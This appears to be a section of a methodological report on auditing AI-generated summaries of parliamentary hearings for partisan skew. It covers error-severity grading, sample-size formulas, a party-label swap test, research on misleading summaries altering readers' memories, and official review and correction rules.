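An error rate counts a loaded verb the same as an invented confession, so annotators should grade each error's severity, still without knowing the speaker's party. Three grades are probably enough. The examples here are lines about the invented bridge hearing.

| Grade | Effect on a reader | Line in the summary | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Gets the position right but the tone wrong | "The witness claimed that the agency learned of the crack in May." | He said so, and nothing in his words suggests doubt. |
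| Serious | Gets the strength or source of a claim wrong | "The engineer said the crack had been there since winter." | She said it may have been, and that she couldn't be sure. |
| Critical | Believes the opposite, or blames the wrong person | "The witness confirmed that the agency knew in March." | He denied it. |

If auditors combine the grades into one score, the weights they choose can determine which party has the worse score. Suppose a summarizer makes 40 minor and 2 critical errors about one party, and 20 minor and 6 critical errors about the other. The first party has the worse score if a critical error counts as fewer than five minor ones, and the second party does if it counts as more than five.

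| Weight of a critical error (minor = 1) | Score for the first party | Score for the other party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 26 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 |

Publishing the counts for each grade avoids the choice. The auditor should also record which party each error helps.

### How many claims to grade

Suppose a summarizer gets 4% of claims about one party wrong and 6% of claims about the other. The usual formula for the number of claims needed from each party is:

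n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. With error rates of 0.04 and 0.06, the part in square brackets is 0.0948 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,860.

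This assumes that every claim is independent, but claims from the same summary tend to be right or wrong together, for instance because the transcript was bad. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of claims per party from each summary and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same summary. With 10 claims and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the requirement to about 2,700 claims per party.

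| Error rates to tell apart | Claims per party if independent | Claims per party, 10 from each summary | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 | 9,780 | 978 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 2,700 | 270 |
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 800 | 80 |
| 4% and 10% | 280 | 410 | 41 |

The last column is based on ten claims about each party per summary. The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption, and the auditor should estimate it in a pilot. If it were 0.2, telling 4% from 6% would take about 5,200 claims per party. With the correlation at 0.05, taking five claims from each summary instead of ten would cut the claims needed to about 2,230 but raise the summaries needed to about 446.

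If two annotators each checked 2,700 claims from each of two parties, they would make 10,800 judgments, which would take 360 hours at two minutes each. A national parliament could staff that work, but a volunteer group probably couldn't. Volunteers could still check a smaller sample for a large gap, such as error rates of 4% and 10%, as long as they didn't report finding no gap as proof of fairness. If the error rate is 5% in a sample of 300 claims from each party, the true rates could still differ by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, even if the claims are independent.

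Careless grading greatly increases the sample size needed. If annotators catch 80% of real errors but also mark 5% of correct claims as wrong, true error rates of 4% and 6% appear as 8% and 9.5%. About half of the marked claims are false alarms, much as in the crowd workers' annotations, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. Detecting it would take about 5,570 independent claims per party, three times as many as with perfect grading. Rechecking the marked claims takes far less work than tripling the sample.

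Critical errors are rare, so measuring how often they occur takes a large sample. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 4,670 independent claims per party. An audit that finds no critical errors in 300 claims shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

Speaking order alone can produce a gap, so the auditor should compare people who spoke at similar points in the proceedings before calling any gap a partisan skew.

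### The swap test

A swap test compares how a summarizer treats the two parties when their members say the same things. The auditor copies a transcript and changes only the names and party labels, so that the same hostile question about a bridge comes from a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. The summarizer processes both versions with the same prompt. Annotators who can't see the labels then grade how each summary reports each statement.

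Suppose both summaries report 1,000 of the same statements, with these results:

| | Right under the Democratic label | Wrong under the Democratic label |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the Republican label | 930 | 15 |
| Wrong under the Republican label | 30 | 25 |

McNemar's test ignores the 955 statements with the same result under both labels. If the label makes no difference, the other 45 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is:

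(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time by chance. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.036. The error rates are 5.5% under the Republican label and 4% under the Democratic one. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and treated these as rates from two separate sets of 1,000 statements, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The swap test can therefore detect smaller differences with the same amount of grading.

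Statements from the same hearing aren't independent here either. If 12 of the 30 came from one chaotic session, the p-value would be too low, and the auditor should use a version of the test that treats each hearing as a unit. Models also word their summaries differently from one run to the next, so generating several summaries of each version gives a steadier result. A statement that appears in only one of the two summaries belongs in a separate comparison of omissions.

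The test is weaker when the model recognizes the real speaker. A famous senator's speech may be in its training data, and a remark about "my years as governor" can identify her under any name. The model may then respond to the person it recognizes, so the new label has little effect. Using recent hearings with little-known speakers reduces this risk. The auditor can also ask the model, in a separate session, to guess who spoke each passage, and exclude the passages it guesses correctly. Giving every speaker an invented name is safer still, but the test then can't measure any effect of fame.

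Swapping names between parties may also put statements under labels they don't fit. If a Republican's speech against gun control appears under a Democrat's name, the model may soften or reverse it to match what Democrats usually say. This can create a false party gap even if the model treats both labels alike. Suppose it misreports 3% of statements that fit the speaker's label and 6% of those that don't, and Republicans made 70% of the statements in the original transcript. If every statement fits its original label and is tested under both, the model misreports 5.1% of statements labeled Democratic and 3.9% of those labeled Republican.

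| Label in the test | Statements that fit the label | Statements that don't fit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 70% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Democratic | 30% | 70% | 5.1% |

Drawing equal numbers of statements from each party would make both rates 4.5%. The auditor should also use the same results to compare the original and swapped versions. More errors in the swapped version would suggest that the model infers speakers' positions from their party.

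Procedural remarks, such as a request for more time, fit either label, but a political bias is unlikely to affect how a model summarizes them. Because the swap test keeps the words the same, it can't detect a model that handles one party's usual vocabulary or accent badly, so an audit also needs to compare real speakers.

### Reviewers who were in the room

An experiment from September 2026 suggests that someone who attended a hearing shouldn't rely on memory to check its summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them either an accurate or a misleading summary.

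SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the method. Participants watched one of two versions of a 25-second animated video, one with a stop sign at the junction and the other with a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary, which named the right sign for some participants and the wrong one for others. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. The main results cover 328 people.

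| Question | Summary | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which sign was at the junction? | Accurate | 83.6% |
| Which sign was at the junction? | Misleading | 44.8% |
| Was it day or night? | Either; neither mentioned it | 96.6% |

Correct answers about the sign were 38.8 percentage points more common after an accurate summary than after a misleading one, and the odds of a correct answer were about six times as high. People who had forgotten the sign and guessed would have been right half the time, so the misleading summary must have led some people to the wrong answer.

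Telling readers that AI had written the summary didn't protect them. Khusainov (2026), in a Russian account of the study, reports that among readers of the misleading version, 46.3% of those who thought AI had written it got the sign right, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants still remembered the video in general, averaging 91.4% on the 11 minor questions.

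The researchers planted the wrong sign, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes change what people remember. It also compared accurate summaries with misleading ones, so part of the 38.8 points may come from accurate summaries helping people who had forgotten the sign. Some participants may have trusted the text because they never noticed the sign, not because the text overwrote their memory. A reviewer would approve the error in either case.

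The models' own summaries of the video were also poor. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 in total, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The test was small, and describing a video is a different task from summarizing a transcript.

A clerk who attends a hearing and reads a summary the next morning is in much the same position as the study participants, but has to remember ten hours of testimony instead of 25 seconds of video. If the summary credits a remark to the wrong witness, the clerk may well remember that witness saying it. Reviewers who attended should therefore write down the main exchanges before reading the summary, then check each of its claims against the recording or transcript.

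Looking for errors in an AI-generated report seems to help protect readers from being misled. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident. Monitoring the report for errors and watching body-camera footage both reduced these effects. The journal abstract calls these safeguards "largely effective", while the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial.

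The false details had more effect on people who identified strongly with the police. Party loyalty might work the same way in a review of a political hearing, which is another reason to have annotators from both sides.

Distrust of AI may not protect reviewers much either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they trusted the reviews more. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they said it was. Reviewers who say they never trust AI summaries should still have to open the recording.

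### Official rules on checking, disclosure and correction

The clearest official procedure for checking speakers applies to transcripts. In the IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), trained editors compare the AI's draft with the audio and verify who is speaking. A senior editor or someone in a similar role then checks the final text against the audio again and confirms that every speaker is correctly identified. The guide describes three ways to identify speakers. In Canada and Estonia, staff write down names and times during the session, which is the most accurate method according to the guide. Bahrain and Brazil use software trained on members' voices. In the third method, software separates the voices and staff add the names.

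The Italian Senate's plan extends human review to summaries. A documentalist, the official who prepares the report, selects a transcript, has the AI draft a summary and corrects the draft before finalizing it. The plan requires the summary to name the speaker of each contribution, and it lists wrong attribution and disproportionate coverage among the likely problems. It doesn't specify how the documentalist should check for them, and it defines success as a "low rate" of hallucinations without giving a number. An audit could set one, such as a maximum rate of critical errors for each party.

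Making staff responsible for a tool's output is also different from measuring its accuracy. In August 2026 the MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how the House of Commons Commission had assessed the accuracy of an AI feature that looks for duplicate written questions. According to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the feature lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar, staff find it helpful, and they remain responsible for reviewing the questions. The answer gave no error rate. Staff also use the older search tools, so they may find duplicates that the AI missed, whereas someone who reviews a hearing summary without going back to the source has no similar way to catch what the AI missed.

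The IPU's general guidelines advise parliaments to try out summaries and debate records in a safe "lab environment" first, and to be extremely cautious about putting AI into core legislative systems. That trial period is a good time for an audit, because the office can still change the prompt or drop the tool without correcting anything it has published.

Courts are revising their AI rules quickly. Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, notes that the Canadian Judicial Council released updated AI guidelines in October, a month after Quebec's courts published theirs. An auditor working for a court should record which version of the rules applied when someone made the summary.

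Disclosure tells readers that they may need to check a summary, but it doesn't undo an error. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings and corrections in two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A general disclaimer had no effect, and a more detailed warning reduced people's trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence. Debunking the specific misinformation did reduce that influence.

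A correction to a hearing summary should be specific, for example: "An earlier version said the witness confirmed that the agency knew about the crack in March. He denied it and said the agency learned of it in May." It should be dated, appear beside the corrected line, and go to everyone who received the earlier version. A general warning at the bottom of the page that AI can make mistakes does not replace a correction.

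The number of correction requests is a poor measure of bias because a party leader has staff who read every summary, while a witness who testified once may never see the summary of their testimony. The auditor should log the requests and their outcomes by party, and keep them separate from the error rates in the random sample.
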